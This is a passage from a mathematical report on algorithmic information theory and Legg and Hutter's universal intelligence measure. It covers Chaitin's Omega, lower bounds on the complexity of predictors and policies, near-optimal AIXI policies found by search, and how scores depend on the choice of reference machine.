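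Each level has its own computable time bound, but no single computable bound works for all levels, because its description would have to be longer than every n. A similar result holds for Gold's learners, which must settle on a program for a function. Adleman and Blum, in *Inductive inference and unsolvability*, proved that this task is exactly as unsolvable as many other problems. As *Algorithmic learning of probability distributions from random data in the limit* (2017) explains, their work and a theorem of Martin's together show that an oracle makes it possible to learn every computable function this way exactly when it can be used to calculate a function that eventually exceeds every computable function. The inequality for K(b) is a finite counterpart of this result for learners that only guess the next digit.

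### Halting information and Chaitin's Ω

Suppose we know a time limit by which a program will have halted if it ever halts. We can then settle whether it halts by running it until that limit, because if it is still running then, it will run forever. Gregory Chaitin's number Ω encodes the answers to all such questions as compactly as possible.

*From Philosophy to Program Size* introduces Ω through the idea behind Legg's count h: to settle which of N programs halt, it is enough to know how many do, which takes only about log₂ N bits. Ω extends this idea to infinitely many programs by adding up weights instead of counting:

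Ω = Σ 2^−|p|, summed over all programs p that halt.

This is the probability that the reference machine halts if a fair coin supplies the bits of its program.

If a machine has only four programs, 0, 10, 110 and 111, and only 0 and 110 halt, then Ω is 1/2 + 1/8 = 0.625, or 0.101 in binary. Someone who knows this value can start all four programs and wait. Once 0 and 110 have halted, their weights, 1/2 and 1/8, add up to Ω, so the other two will never halt. A universal machine has infinitely many programs, but *Irreducible Complexity in Pure Mathematics* shows that the first N bits of Ω are enough to determine which programs of up to N bits halt. Someone who knows those bits can run more and more programs for longer and longer, adding the weight of each one that halts, until the first N bits of the total match. No other program of up to N bits can then halt, because its weight would take the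 total above Ω.

Calude and colleagues calculated that the first 7,780 bits of Ω, for a machine they designed, are enough to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, according to Barmpalias (2017) in *Aspects of Chaitin's Omega*. Extracting the answer would take unrealistically long. The bits are also hard to obtain, because calculating N of them takes a program of about N bits, according to *The Halting Probability Omega*. *Computing A Glimpse of Randomness* gives the first 64 bits for one machine, derived from all its halting programs of up to 84 bits.

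*Irreducible Complexity in Pure Mathematics* notes that the stage at which the first N bits of Ω become correct grows faster than any computable function of N. Given a number t at least as large as that stage, we could run every program of up to t bits for t steps, add up the weights of those that halted, and read off the first N bits of Ω. Describing t and N must therefore take about N bits, just as describing a sufficient time bound for level n takes about n bits.

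But the n bits in Legg's predictor differ from the first n bits of Ω, because h counts programs that keep printing forever, while Ω concerns programs that halt. If a program halts, we can confirm it by running the program long enough. Waiting can neither confirm nor refute that a program prints forever, because a program that has gone quiet might still print another digit. A halting oracle would reveal that a program had printed its last digit, but no single answer from it would establish that the program never stalls.

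*Random numbers as probabilities of machine behaviour* (Barmpalias, Cenzer and Porter, 2016) studies the probability that a universal machine prints forever when it runs on random input. It proves that the digits of this probability are algorithmically random even relative to the halting problem, so a halting oracle would not make them compressible. The same oracle would let anyone calculate the digits of Ω. This probability, the counterpart of h, is therefore one level above Ω in difficulty, although both concern whether programs continue or stop.

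### If the physical world is cheap to compute

All the sequences that require long predictors are computable but prohibitively slow to compute, and nature may contain no such sequences. In his thesis, Legg argues that a computer could in principle simulate every law of standard physics, and that quantum and chaotic systems can be extremely hard to compute without being incomputable. His argument supports the claim that physical processes are computable, but it sets no limit on how long the computation might take.

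Suppose also that a computer can simulate any physical process with at most an exponential slowdown, which is plausible but unproven. If an instrument records one digit per second, some program could then compute the kth digit in time at most exponential in k. A time limit such as 2^(2^k) would eventually exceed this, so one short predictor would learn every such record, however complex, and Legg's theorem would give no reason to expect a predictor of these records to be long. Truly random events would need separate treatment, because they need not produce a computable sequence.

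Building a computer to print one of the slow sequences would not provide a counterexample, as long as the observer also has a clock. Suppose the computer runs the program for the sequence in Theorem 6.1, and an observer writes down one symbol per step, either a blank while the computer is working or a digit when it prints one. A program can produce this record quickly, because the kth symbol depends on only k steps of the computation. By Lemma 6.2, a predictor of fixed length learns the whole record, including when each digit will appear and what it will be. Deleting the blanks removes the information about running times, and predicting the remaining digits again requires a predictor of about n bits. *Learning Algorithms in the Limit* (2025) develops a related idea and sets out to prove that a learner can eventually identify every computable function from "computational observations".

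Legg considered restricting the problem to sequences that are quick to compute, but objected that this makes prediction in the limit trivial, because the simple predictor from Lemma 6.2 learns them all. "Trivial" here means that a short program eventually succeeds, even if it needs too much computation to run in practice. He made the same objection to limiting the memory of the program that generates the sequence. A program with s bits of memory has at most about 2^s states, so it must eventually return to an earlier one. From then on its output repeats, and the search for repeating blocks is enough to learn it.

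He also considers changing the predictors. Giving them an oracle would make them even less realistic. Restricting their resources without restricting the sequences would only remove some candidates, and the lower bound would still apply to the rest. He suggests that the best course may be to restrict both the sequences and the predictors, and to ask how quickly a predictor learns as well as whether it eventually does. He expects this to be much harder to analyse.

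In his thesis, Legg mentions two measures, Leonid Levin's Kt complexity and Jürgen Schmidhuber's Speed prior, that depend on a program's running time as well as its length. He finds this intuitively reasonable, because we would not usually call a very short program simple if it took an enormous time to run. But he warns that many basic questions about such measures remain unsolved.

Legg's objection is correct, but it limits what his theorem can show about the physical world. If every physical process takes little computation, a short program is enough for eventual prediction, and a long one could be necessary only because of limits on the predictor's running time or on how quickly it must learn.

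## From predictors to agents: what a high intelligence score requires

A lower bound on predictors applies to agents only if acting well requires predicting well. Legg argued in 2006 that it does. An agent has to choose the actions that will bring the most reward, but it cannot know in advance which these are, so it must predict them. He concluded that his results also apply to reinforcement learners (programs that learn from rewards), and that very powerful computable ones are necessarily complex. His argument is a paragraph of prose and does not involve the intelligence score Υ. Legg repeated it in his thesis, where he also wrote that he knew of no theorem limiting the Υ of computable agents.

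A bound on Υ needs its own construction, because earning reward differs from predicting sequences. An agent can succeed without predicting anything if the environment always gives full reward. A predictor can make a billion errors and still count as having learned a sequence, but the rewards that make up Υ total at most 1 in any environment, so an agent that starts acting correctly after a billion steps may have almost no reward left to earn. Υ is also a weighted sum over environments, whereas the predictor theorem requires success on every sequence up to some level of complexity.

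### The diagonal environment

The diagonal sequence has a direct counterpart for agents. Let π be a deterministic policy with at least two available actions. At each step, its diagonal environment runs a copy of π on the history so far to find the action π would take. The reward at step k is 2^−k if the agent's action differs from that one, and 0 otherwise. The observation is always blank.

In this environment π receives no reward, because it always takes the same action as its copy. A policy that always takes a different action from the copy receives 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 1, the maximum total reward in any environment. Leike and Hutter use the reverse of this construction for another purpose. Their environment simulates a policy and gives no further reward once the agent departs from it.

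For example, a policy with two buttons might press left first, then repeat its last press if it was rewarded and switch otherwise. In its diagonal environment, this policy presses left, right, left, right and never receives a reward. The successful rule is to press right first, switch after every rewarded press and repeat after every unrewarded one. An agent with this rule presses right, left, right, left and is rewarded every time.

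A program for the diagonal environment can consist of the shortest program for π and fixed instructions for running it, comparing the actions and giving the reward. If c is now the length of these instructions, the environment's complexity is at most K(π) + c. A fixed routine can convert this program into the environment's number in Legg and Hutter's list, which adds only a constant that we can include in c.

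Choosing actions at random doesn't solve the problem. As with random guesses at a sequence, the environment can estimate the probability of each action and reward only the less likely one. With two actions and estimates accurate to half a percentage point, π has at most a 50.5% chance of a reward at each step. Its expected total is at most 0.505, while a policy that always takes the rewarded action gets 1. The guaranteed loss is about half as large as for a deterministic policy, which changes the bounds below by about one bit. With ten actions, the least likely one has a probability of at most 10%, so π does even worse.

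### The guaranteed loss

For each environment, multiply its weight 2^−K(μ) by the informed optimum, the reward available to a policy that knows the environment from the start. The sum over all environments is the weighted informed optimum. A policy's shortfall from this total is the sum of its weighted losses in the separate environments. None of these losses can be negative, and a deterministic policy loses the full reward of 1 in its diagonal environment, so

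shortfall of π ≥ 2^−(K(π)+c).

A policy with a shortfall below ε must therefore satisfy

K(π) ≥ log₂(1/ε) − c.

Legg states neither inequality, but both follow from his method. They only weakly constrain how long a good policy must be. If K(π) is 100, the guaranteed loss is only about 10^−30, and the factor 2^−c makes it smaller still. Each additional bit of K(π) halves the guaranteed loss.

The second inequality also has a more serious weakness, because no policy, however long, can come arbitrarily close to the informed optimum. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks about each in turn, "Yes or No?" Answering "Yes" wins the note, but a player who answers "Yes" to the thirteenth question is shot, and nothing in the first twelve rounds warns of this. They use the game to argue that intelligence means choosing the action most likely to succeed,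 even if it sometimes fails.

Legg's example of two unmarked doors shows how large the unavoidable loss can be. Suppose the full reward lies behind the left door in one environment and behind the right door in the other, and each environment has a complexity of 20 bits. A policy that chooses the left door with probability p loses (1 − p) × 2^−20 in the first environment and p × 2^−20 in the second. The total loss is 2^−20, or about one in a million, whatever the value of p, so even AIXI cannot avoid it. The lower bound on K(π) from the inequality can therefore never exceed 20 − c bits, and it is trivial if c is 20 or more. A more useful bound has to compare a policy with AIXI, which does as well as any uninformed policy can.

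### Falling short of AIXI

The diagonal environment doesn't immediately yield a bound relative to AIXI's score, because a policy that does well there might lose more in other environments than it gains. Leike and Hutter state that no computable policy attains the maximum score, since AIXI is incomputable. In their setting, rewards lie between 0 and 1 and discounting makes later ones count for less, so the diagonal environment can give a reward of 1 for every differing action. This provides a direct argument for their statement.

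In its diagonal environment, a computable, deterministic policy π receives zero reward at every step. As the zeros accumulate, AIXI's mixture of environments increasingly predicts that following π will bring more of them. The diagonal environment fits this history exactly, so its share of the mixture never falls below its initial weight, w. Eventually the expected value of continuing with π drops below w. But switching to actions that π would not take has an expected value of at least w, because it earns the maximum reward if the diagonal environment is the true one. A policy that follows π until that point and then switches therefore scores higher than π.

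The statement has one exception. The paper's assumptions also allow a discount rule that gives rewards zero weight after some step m. A finite table of AIXI's first m choices then attains the maximum exactly, and a program can contain that table.

Apart from this exception, the required description length grows without limit as the shortfall from AIXI approaches zero. Only finitely many policies have complexity at most k, and each deterministic one falls short of AIXI by some positive amount. A deterministic policy with a smaller shortfall than all of these must therefore have complexity greater than k.

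The growth could be extremely slow. If each reward counts half as much as the one before, a suitable moment to switch away from π comes within about 4/w steps, but by then the remaining rewards may count for only about 2^(−4/w) of the total. Working this through gives

K(π) ≥ log₂ log₂(1/ε) − c₂

for a policy within ε of AIXI's score, where c₂ is another constant. Even for ε = 10^−30, the double logarithm is less than 7.

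In 2008 Legg wrote that a theorem limiting the Υ of computable agents would suggest that his definition was perhaps too broad. Leike and Hutter's statement is such a limit, but it doesn't relate a policy's shortfall to the policy's length. The double-logarithmic bound is newly derived from the diagonal environment, and it is unclear whether anyone has published a stronger one.

### Near-optimal policies

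Computable policies can nevertheless come as close to AIXI's score as we like. Leike and Hutter prove this by copying AIXI's choices for the first k steps into a table and using one fixed action afterwards. If two policies agree for k steps, their scores differ by at most the share of the total discount weight that comes after step k. With a discount factor of 0.95, this share is 0.95^k, which falls below 1% at k = 90. No general method can calculate the table's entries, but the table is finite, so some program contains it.

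The result also holds for the 2007 definition of Υ, which has no discount factor. AIXI's expected reward at each step, averaged over all environments by weight, is non-negative, and these values sum to at most 1. The values after some step k therefore sum to less than ε, so a policy that copies AIXI's first k choices loses less than ε. However, k may be enormous, because an environment with a short program can delay its reward for an extremely long time. If infinitely many different rewards are possible, the table must also omit some very unlikely histories to stay finite.

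Such a table for 90 steps has about 2^90 entries, or roughly 10^27, if the environment can respond in two ways at each step. But the table's size gives only an upper bound on the policy's description complexity. A far shorter program can find a good table by search if it contains the first few binary digits of AIXI's score.

The program works through all finite tables in parallel. In Leike and Hutter's setting, with a discount rule that a program can calculate, it can approach each table's score from below by running more and more programs for environments and adding up the weighted rewards found so far. It stops when the score established for some table exceeds the stored value minus 2^−m, where m is the number of stored digits. This must happen eventually, because tables exist that come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score. The stored value is itself less than 2^−m below AIXI's score, so the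 chosen table falls short by less than 2^−(m−1). The program's length gives

K(π) ≤ m + 2 log₂ m + c₃,

where c₃ covers the fixed search instructions.

Eight binary digits are enough to come within 0.01 of AIXI's score, with about six more bits to mark where they end. These 14 bits and the search instructions replace a table of 10^27 entries. With 100 digits, the policy comes within about 10^−30. Like the count h in the near-optimal predictor, the digits determine when the program can stop searching. If the stored value is too high, the search may never end, and if it is too low, the program may stop at a worse table. Eight digits have only 256 possible values, so one of 256 short programs is near-optimal, but no general method can identify it. The search would also take far too long on any real computer.

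This argument shows that, in the paper's wider class of environments, a policy can have nearly the highest possible Υ without a long description. It relies on that class because a program cannot recognise which environments to include under the 2007 definition. The argument is not in the paper, but it follows easily from the theorem there.

### Covering every environment and scoring well on average

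Legg's conclusion about reinforcement learners is correct for a more demanding standard. Consider environments in which an agent can recover from any mistake, and say that a policy covers level n if, in every such environment of complexity at most n, it eventually earns as much per step as an informed policy. In the version that pays 1 for every differing action, the diagonal environment of π allows recovery, because an action that π would not take pays at every step, whatever happened earlier. But π never earns anything there. The environment's complexity must therefore exceed n, and since that complexity is at most K(π) + c, a policy that covers level n satisfies

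K(π) ≥ n − c.

Coverage is demanding because one policy must handle all these environments. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (Alexander, 2019) proves that for any deterministic agent and any single deterministic environment, another agent can earn the same total reward by replaying the first agent's actions and ignoring everything it observes. Such a stored routine can do perfectly in one environment and fail in another.

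A high Υ score does not require this. An environment with a complexity of 1,000 bits has a weight of about 10^−301, so failing there completely lowers a policy's score by at most that amount. Failing in a trillion trillion such environments would lower it by at most about 10^−277.

Coverage does not guarantee a high score either. A policy could repeat one action for a billion steps before it begins to learn. The delay would add few bits to its description, and the policy could still cover the same level, but it would miss practically all the reward in any environment where the reward available at step k is 2^−k.

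### The weight of complex environments

Each complex environment has little effect on an agent's score, but together they could still matter, because there are more environments at higher levels of complexity. Alexander considers Υ biased towards simple environments. He writes that almost all environments have a complexity above 100, but that an agent's score depends almost completely on those with a complexity of 100 or less. The first claim is true, since there are infinitely many environments and fewer than 2^101 of them have a complexity of 100 or less. He gives no calculation for the second claim. The estimate below, made for this report, checks it.

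If 2^m environments had complexity m, each with a weight of 2^−m, every level would have a total weight of 1 and the sum over all levels would be infinite. Prefix programs rule this out, because part of each program has to indicate where the program ends. A standard result is that only about 2^(m−K(m)) objects have complexity m, where K(m) is the number of bits needed to specify the number m itself. The total weight at level m is therefore about

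2^(m−K(m)) × 2^−m = 2^−K(m).

This falls slowly, because specifying a number takes few bits. With the code that writes m in about log₂ m + 2 log₂ log₂ m bits, the weight at level m is about 1/(m (log₂ m)²). Adding this up from m = 2 gives the following shares:

| Complexity above | Share of total weight |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 7% |
| 1,000,000 | 3.4% |
| 1,000,000,000,000 | 1.7% |

These percentages are only illustrative, because the count of objects is accurate only up to a constant factor that depends on the reference machine. An unusual machine could place nearly all the weight above 100. The slow decline is more reliable, because K(m) can be smaller than the length of this code but cannot exceed it by more than a constant. The true weight at each level is therefore at least a fixed fraction of the estimate.

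Alexander is right that simple environments have far more influence than their number would suggest, but "almost completely" is not justified. The estimate gives environments above complexity 100 about a tenth of the total weight. Their share would be about 10^−30, small enough to support his claim, if the total weight at each complexity level fell as fast as the weight of a single environment.

This tenth would favour long policies only if a policy needed a long description to obtain it. Some of the weight at high levels comes from environments that combine a short rule with a long block of arbitrary digits. In one family of these environments, the agent guesses the digits of a repeating block and receives a reward for each correct guess. A short policy can learn the block by observation. In another, the agent's first 1,000 actions must match a hidden password, with no hints and no second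 attempt. Storing one of these passwords would add about 1,000 bits to a policy's description and raise its score by less than 2^−1000. The search program with eight stored digits already takes the entire range of complexities into account, and scores within 0.01 of AIXI.

Alexander's own method for comparing two agents goes to the opposite extreme. Each environment in an infinite list votes for the agent that earns more in it, by any margin, and an ultrafilter determines which sets of voters win. In the versions that mainly interest him, no finite set of voters can affect the result. If the list contains each environment once, the votes of the finitely many environments with complexity up to 100 make no difference.

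### Legg's ranking of simple agents

Legg ranks several example agents to show what Υ measures. An agent that acts at random has the lowest score among those not trying to do badly. Deep Blue also scores very low, and even an agent that can learn to predict only the sequences 0000... and 1111... ranks above it. Legg admits that this is counterintuitive, but he explains that these sequences have much shorter programs than chess and that Deep Blue cannot learn them.

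The next agents are general learners of increasing ability. The basic one keeps a table of past rewards and takes the action with the best record 90% of the time and a random action otherwise. It fails in an environment that rewards any action that differs from the last, because it doesn't take its last action into account. An agent that keeps records for the last two steps can learn to alternate.

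Both agents do badly in an environment modelled on a playground slide. At step k, an agent at the bottom can rest for a reward of 2^−(k+4) or climb for no reward. An agent that climbs slides down at the next step and receives 2^−(k+1). Climbing and sliding earns more than five times as much as resting twice. The first two agents consider only the next reward, so they climb only when they act at random. A third agent adds its estimates of the next two rewards and chooses to climb.

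These improvements add very little to a program's description. Once the program has a general routine for keeping records over several steps, extending its memory from two steps to a thousand means changing one number, which takes roughly 15 bits. The chess knowledge in Deep Blue can add far more to its description while hardly affecting its score. In these examples, methods that work in many simple environments raise Υ, and such methods can be short.

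The ranking of the learners is plausible but not proved. Legg argues that an agent with a longer memory can adapt to any regularity that the basic learner can. But a larger table takes longer to fill, and slow learning can lower an agent's score. His alternation environment gives a reward of 2^−k at step k, so an agent that begins to alternate at step 10 has about 0.2% of the total reward left to earn. If the reward at step k were 1/(k(k+1)), which also adds up to 1, 10% would remain. When rewards shrink as fast as Legg's, lucky early actions can affect the score more than the ability to learn does.

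Legg and Hutter write that it is usually difficult to establish which of two more complex agents has the higher score. They also leave open how a human would compare with some machine learning algorithms, since much of the brain is specialised for processing information from the human senses.

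## How the answer depends on the reference machine and the choice of environments

A policy's Υ score depends on the reference machine, because an environment's weight depends on the length of its shortest program on that machine. The bound on predictors also depends on the machine, but only through a constant, whereas almost any policy can get a Υ score close to the maximum on a suitably chosen machine.

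### The effect of a constant on K and on Υ

Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, shows how much a string's complexity can differ between two universal machines. On an ordinary machine, a string of a million coin tosses has a complexity of about a million bits. A modified machine prints this string when given the program 0, and when a program starts with 1, it runs the rest as the ordinary machine would. The modified machine is still universal, but the string's complexity on it is 1 bit.

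Now suppose the one-bit program instead runs a predictor that has a million-bit description on the ordinary machine and covers a level n close to a million. On the modified machine, this predictor has complexity 1. Legg's bound K(p) ≥ n − c still holds, because the constant c for this machine is about a million. The constant is that large because a program for the predictor's diagonal sequence can't use the one-bit code and has to contain the whole predictor.

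At level one billion, the shortcut hardly matters. Adding about a million bits turns any program for the modified machine into one for the ordinary machine, so a predictor that covers this level needs at least about 999 million bits on either machine. Changing the machine has just as little effect on the bound for policies that cover level n in every environment that allows recovery.

Adding a constant c to K(μ) multiplies the weight 2^−K(μ) in Υ by 2^−c. If changing the reference machine alters complexities by up to 10 bits, each weight can rise or fall by a factor of up to 1,024. In the predictor bound, growth in n eventually outweighs the constant, but Υ stays between 0 and 1 and has no growing term to outweigh the change in weights.

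The three invented environments from the first section show the effect. Suppose that a new machine runs the board game when its program is 0, and that programs for the other two environments each gain an initial 1:

| Environment | New K(μ) | New weight | Specialised policy: weight × V | General policy: weight × V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One button pays | 4 | 0.0625 | 0.0062 | 0.0500 |
| Alternation pays | 6 | 0.0156 | 0.0016 | 0.0094 |
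| Board game | 1 | 0.5000 | 0.5000 | 0.1000 |
| Υ | | | 0.5078 | 0.1594 |

On the original machine, the general policy scores seven times as high as the specialised one. On the new machine, the specialised policy scores three times as high as the general one, although both behave exactly as before.

### A one-line policy close to the maximum

Suppose an environment has two buttons. At the first step, pressing left brings the full reward of 1, and pressing right means that no reward ever comes. Suppose also that a new reference machine runs this environment when given the program 0. When given ten 1s followed by an ordinary program, it runs that program as usual. No other programs are valid.

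The two-button environment has a weight of 1/2, and all the others together have less than 2^−10, or about 0.001. The policy "always press left" therefore scores at least 0.5, and no policy can reach 0.501. Any policy that presses right first scores less than 0.001, however well it learns afterwards. This includes AIXI, using the ordinary machine's prior, if it happens to press right first. If it presses left first, we can swap the buttons in the two-button environment so that it still scores less than 0.001. Leike and Hutter use a similar example in which the favoured environment has a weight of 0.999, so no policy scores between 0.001 and 0.999.

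A high score requires almost no description on this machine, but it can require a long one on another. For example, the program 0 could instead run an environment that rewards the agent only if its first million actions match a password generated by a million coin tosses. A deterministic policy that earns this reward must contain the password, so describing the policy normally takes about a million bits. A deterministic policy without the password scores less than 0.001.

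The search program from the previous section limits how much the choice of reference machine can lengthen the required policy. It finds a near-optimal policy from a few stored digits of AIXI's score, and its fixed instructions must include a description of the reference machine. In Leike and Hutter's setting, a score within 0.01 of the maximum therefore never requires a policy much longer than that description. The password machine can require a million-bit policy only because it contains a million-bit password.

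### A prior that traps AIXI

A bad choice of machine can also make AIXI act badly. Leike and Hutter take any computable policy π and a small number ε. They define an environment that behaves exactly like AIXI's usual mixture of environments as long as the agent follows π, but gives no reward once the agent has departed from π. Their new prior gives this environment a weight of 1/2 and the usual mixture a weight of ε/2.

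While AIXI follows π, the threatening environment and the usual mixture make identical predictions, so no observation can change their relative weights. Departing from π earns no reward if the threat is real and at most the maximum reward if it isn't. The expected value of departing is therefore at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. AIXI keeps following π as long as it expects more than ε from doing so. Leike and Hutter call a prior that has this effect a dogmatic prior.

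Suppose the task is to predict binary digits, with a reward of 1 for each correct guess, and π gets only every third digit right. With ε = 0.01, AIXI values π at about one third and any departure from it at less than 0.01, so it follows π and also gets a third of the digits right. Guessing by coin toss would get half right. An agent that cares only about the next reward avoids this problem, because the threat is to later rewards.

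Solomonoff's predictor can correct a bad prior after a limited number of errors, because it sees the next digit whatever it guessed. AIXI sees only the consequences of the actions it takes. It learns to predict those correctly, but it may never find out that another action would have been better.

For every computable policy, even one that does nothing, there is a reference machine on which its Υ is within ε of the maximum. Conversely, an AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score close to the minimum when an ordinary machine sets the environments' weights. For agents that live for m steps, Leike and Hutter construct a machine on which all policies score the same. Each program for this machine begins with m arbitrary bits, which scramble the agent's m actions so that its choices don't affect its score.

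Pareto optimality drops the weights and requires only that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy meets this standard, so it can't rank them. If a rival does better in one environment, another environment reproduces the history up to the point where the two policies differ, then gives reward forever if the agent takes the original policy's action and never if it takes the rival's. A claim that high Υ does or doesn't require a complex agent therefore has to specify the reference machine.

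### Choosing a simple or natural machine

Legg suggested limiting the complexity of the reference machine, for example by limiting its number of states and symbols. This limit excludes the password machine, and in Leike and Hutter's setting a near-maximal Υ could require a very long policy only with that machine. Legg also expected switching between simple machines to have little effect on the scores of highly intelligent agents.

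However, it doesn't clearly exclude machines that favour a simple policy. The two-button machine needs only a few more rules than an ordinary one. Leike and Hutter consider requiring short translators in both directions between the chosen machine and a standard one. A machine with a dogmatic prior and ε = 0.01 needs only 7 extra bits to run the standard machine's programs. The reverse translator must describe π, ε and the standard machine, so it is long only if one of those descriptions is long. Leike and Hutter also point out that the requirement leaves the choice of standard machine open.

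*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) shows that choosing a reference machine amounts to choosing a way to encode Turing machines as strings. It may be easier to argue that an encoding is natural than that a machine is, but people could still favour different encodings.

Müller looked for a mathematical test of which machines are natural. His modified machine can imitate the ordinary one after reading a single 1, while the ordinary machine needs about a million particular bits to imitate the modified one. He therefore considered a random walk among machines. Each coin toss gives the current machine an input bit, and the walk moves to whichever machine the current one then imitates. If the walk settled into stable long-run frequencies, the natural machines would be the ones it visited often.

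The random walk between universal machines does not settle. Müller constructs an endless chain of these machines in which the walk goes from the ith to the next with probability 1 − 2^−i. Multiplying these probabilities gives at least a 28% chance that a walk starting at the first machine follows the chain forever without returning.

Some restricted sets of machines have stable frequencies. But any computable relabelling of their outputs produces another set with the same frequencies, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer the original labels. The same ambiguity affects K(μ), because Legg and Hutter measure the complexity of an environment's number in a list. A different numbering could swap the complexities of a simple button task and chess. Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine must fail. He proved this only for his own method, but anyone who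 proposes another purely mathematical method would have to answer the relabelling argument. His result does not rule out a good reason from outside mathematics, such as physics, for preferring certain labels.

### Letting agents keep their memory

The neuroscientist Peter Dayan suggested to Legg that agents could keep their memory from one test environment to the next. An agent could then learn which environments the reference machine gives the most weight. On the two-button machine, an agent that pressed right in its first test would soon discover that nearly all the tests reward pressing left. Because each test starts afresh, a fatal mistake in one would also not ruin the agent's results in the others.

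Learning across many tests makes the choice of machine unimportant in the long run, but it also makes a long policy unnecessary. Suppose that each test lasts a fixed number of steps and uses a new environment drawn at random from the machine's prior. There are only finitely many deterministic policies for a test of this length. A short program can try each of them in many tests and then use the one with the best average, adding further trials from time to time. Its average score approaches the maximum on any machine, although the program contains no information about the machine.

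Testing every policy would be impractical, because even with two actions, two possible responses and ten steps, there are 2^1023 policies, or about 10^308. A better learner could exploit similarities between tests, but no learner could quickly find a million-bit password without hints. Under Dayan's suggestion, the answer would therefore depend on the amount of practice instead of the reference machine.

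### A practical test on one machine

In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) tested agents using a specific reference machine based on BF, a programming language with eight symbols, to which they added a ninth that produces a random value. Random strings of symbols served as environments, so shorter programs came up more often. Each environment had 1,000 computation steps per interaction to produce a reward between −100 and 100, and the test discarded programs that took longer. An initial bit determined whether all rewards had their signs reversed, which gives a randomly acting agent an average reward of zero.

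Most agents were tested on 10,000 sampled programs. In episodes of 100,000 interactions, the agents ranked in the expected order. An agent that only averaged the past reward for each action scored just above random. Three versions of Q-learning, a standard learning method, came next, and MC-AIXI, a practical approximation of AIXI, came first. MC-AIXI lost its lead in shorter episodes because it learned more slowly.

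The order stayed much the same when Legg and Veness changed the number of symbols on the tape, enlarged the observations, swapped the positions of reward and observation, or allowed more computation. This stability is reassuring, but these are all small changes to one language. Legg and Veness acknowledge that BF is a single data point, but note that it was the first machine they tried. Their results are evidence that a natural machine can give sensible rankings, but they don't show how different the rankings would be on an equally natural machine of another design.

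They also varied two settings of MC-AIXI. Simulating more futures per decision consistently raised its score. Basing predictions on more history stopped helping noticeably once the depth reached 8, although the error margins were wide and longer episodes might have changed this. Each setting is a single number, so neither adds much to the program's description complexity.

For any fixed episode length, a policy not much longer than a description of the test can achieve a near-maximal score. Because every environment has a time limit, a program can calculate any policy's average score as accurately as needed and search through all policies for a good one. Like the other exhaustive searches, this would take far too long to run.

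### Weights that penalise running time

Another approach is to change how much each environment counts, for example by using Levin's Kt complexity. Insa-Cabrera, Hernandez-Orallo and colleagues (2012), in *The anYnt Project Intelligence Test*, give its formula, in which the minimum is over programs p that produce x:

Kt(x) = min { length of p + log(running time of p) }.

Program length plus the base-2 logarithm of running time is 150 both for a 100-bit program that runs for 2^50 steps and for a 140-bit program that runs for 2^10 steps. A weight of 2^−Kt divides the usual weight of a program by its running time. Schmidhuber's speed prior likewise gives less probability to data that take longer to compute.

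Suppose we weight environments this way over a fixed number of interactions, with total reward of at most 1. Environment programs that need more than 2^j computation steps then have a combined weight of at most 2^−j, because their ordinary weights add up to no more than 1 and each is divided by more than 2^j. A separate program can ignore them, run all the others to completion and calculate any policy's score to within 2^−j. It can then compare all policies and choose a nearly optimal one.

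This search no longer needs stored digits of AIXI's score to determine when to stop. It needs only fixed instructions, the number of interactions and the desired accuracy, so a near-maximal score doesn't require a policy with a long description. The answer still depends on the reference machine, because a favoured environment can still have a short, fast program on that machine.

A requirement on length and time together does survive. If a policy has a description of L bits and takes T computation steps, a program for its diagonal environment has about the same length and takes only moderately longer. The Kt complexity of that environment is therefore at most about L + log₂ T, and the policy earns nothing there. An agent that earns some reward in every environment up to level n where reward is available must satisfy

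L + log₂ T ≥ n − c,

where c covers the fixed instructions and the extra time, for a suitably efficient machine. At level 100, ignoring the constant, a 40-bit policy would need about 2^60 steps. This agrees with the earlier finding that a short predictor can learn all the sequences that meet a time limit, but only by a very slow search.

### Hierarchies of harder environments

Υ gives more weight to easy environments than to hard ones. In *Measuring Agent Intelligence via Hierarchies of Environments*, Hibbard emphasizes hard ones instead. He arranges sets of environments in order of increasing difficulty and defines an agent's intelligence as the position of the hardest set it can pass. One version uses Turing machines, and another uses finite-state machines, which have a fixed amount of memory.

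Whether a high position requires a long description depends on what makes a set difficult. If passing set n meant eventually matching an informed policy in every environment that allows recovery and has complexity at most n, the coverage bound would apply directly and restore Legg's conclusion. The agent's description would need at least n − c bits, and changing the reference machine would change only the constant c.

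If the sets contained deterministic finite-state environments with at most n states, the requirement would almost disappear. A program could list all these environments, drop each one when it contradicts the program's history, and follow the plan with the highest long-run reward in any environment that remains. Where recovery is always possible, the program would eventually earn as much reward per step as an informed policy. Its description would need only n and fixed instructions, which take about 2 log₂ n bits plus a constant. The diagonal construction doesn't work here because an environment with a fixed number of states can't generally simulate an agent whose memory keeps growing.

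Another way to order opponents is by running time. In 2011, Hibbard proposed an intelligence measure for a game in which agents try to predict an adversary's output. *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate* (2021) reinterprets this measure. It separates his basic idea, that an agent's intelligence depends on how fast the running times of the opponents it defeats can grow, from his way of measuring growth, which it calls somewhat arbitrary. As with the time limits for predictors, a short agent can score extremely high on such a scale, but not arbitrarily high.

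### Bennett's objection

Michael Timothy Bennett, who works on the theory of general intelligence, objects to treating complexity as a property of software. A program does nothing until an interpreter runs it, and its length depends on the interpreter. He concludes that complexity cannot support objective claims about the intelligence of software alone.

The objection is correct for Υ. Leike and Hutter show that changing the interpreter can move the same policy from one end of the scale to the other. The objection is also correct for statements about the exact complexity of a single program, as Müller's example of a million coin tosses with a one-bit description illustrates.

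The best reply is that Legg's theorem holds on every universal machine, so predictors must become longer without limit as they cover higher levels, whichever machine we choose. K(p) depends on a predictor's guesses, not its program text, and changing the universal machine alters it by at most a fixed number of bits. If someone builds most of a predictor into the machine, we can describe both on another machine and count the bits there.

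This reply doesn't make short descriptions objective. If an agent's description is 5,000 bits long, a 5,000-bit translator between reference machines could account for all of that length, so we have to specify the machine when we state the agent's complexity. The statement is then objective, but it describes the agent and the machine together.

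## Short programs that reach high performance by search, and the limits of proof

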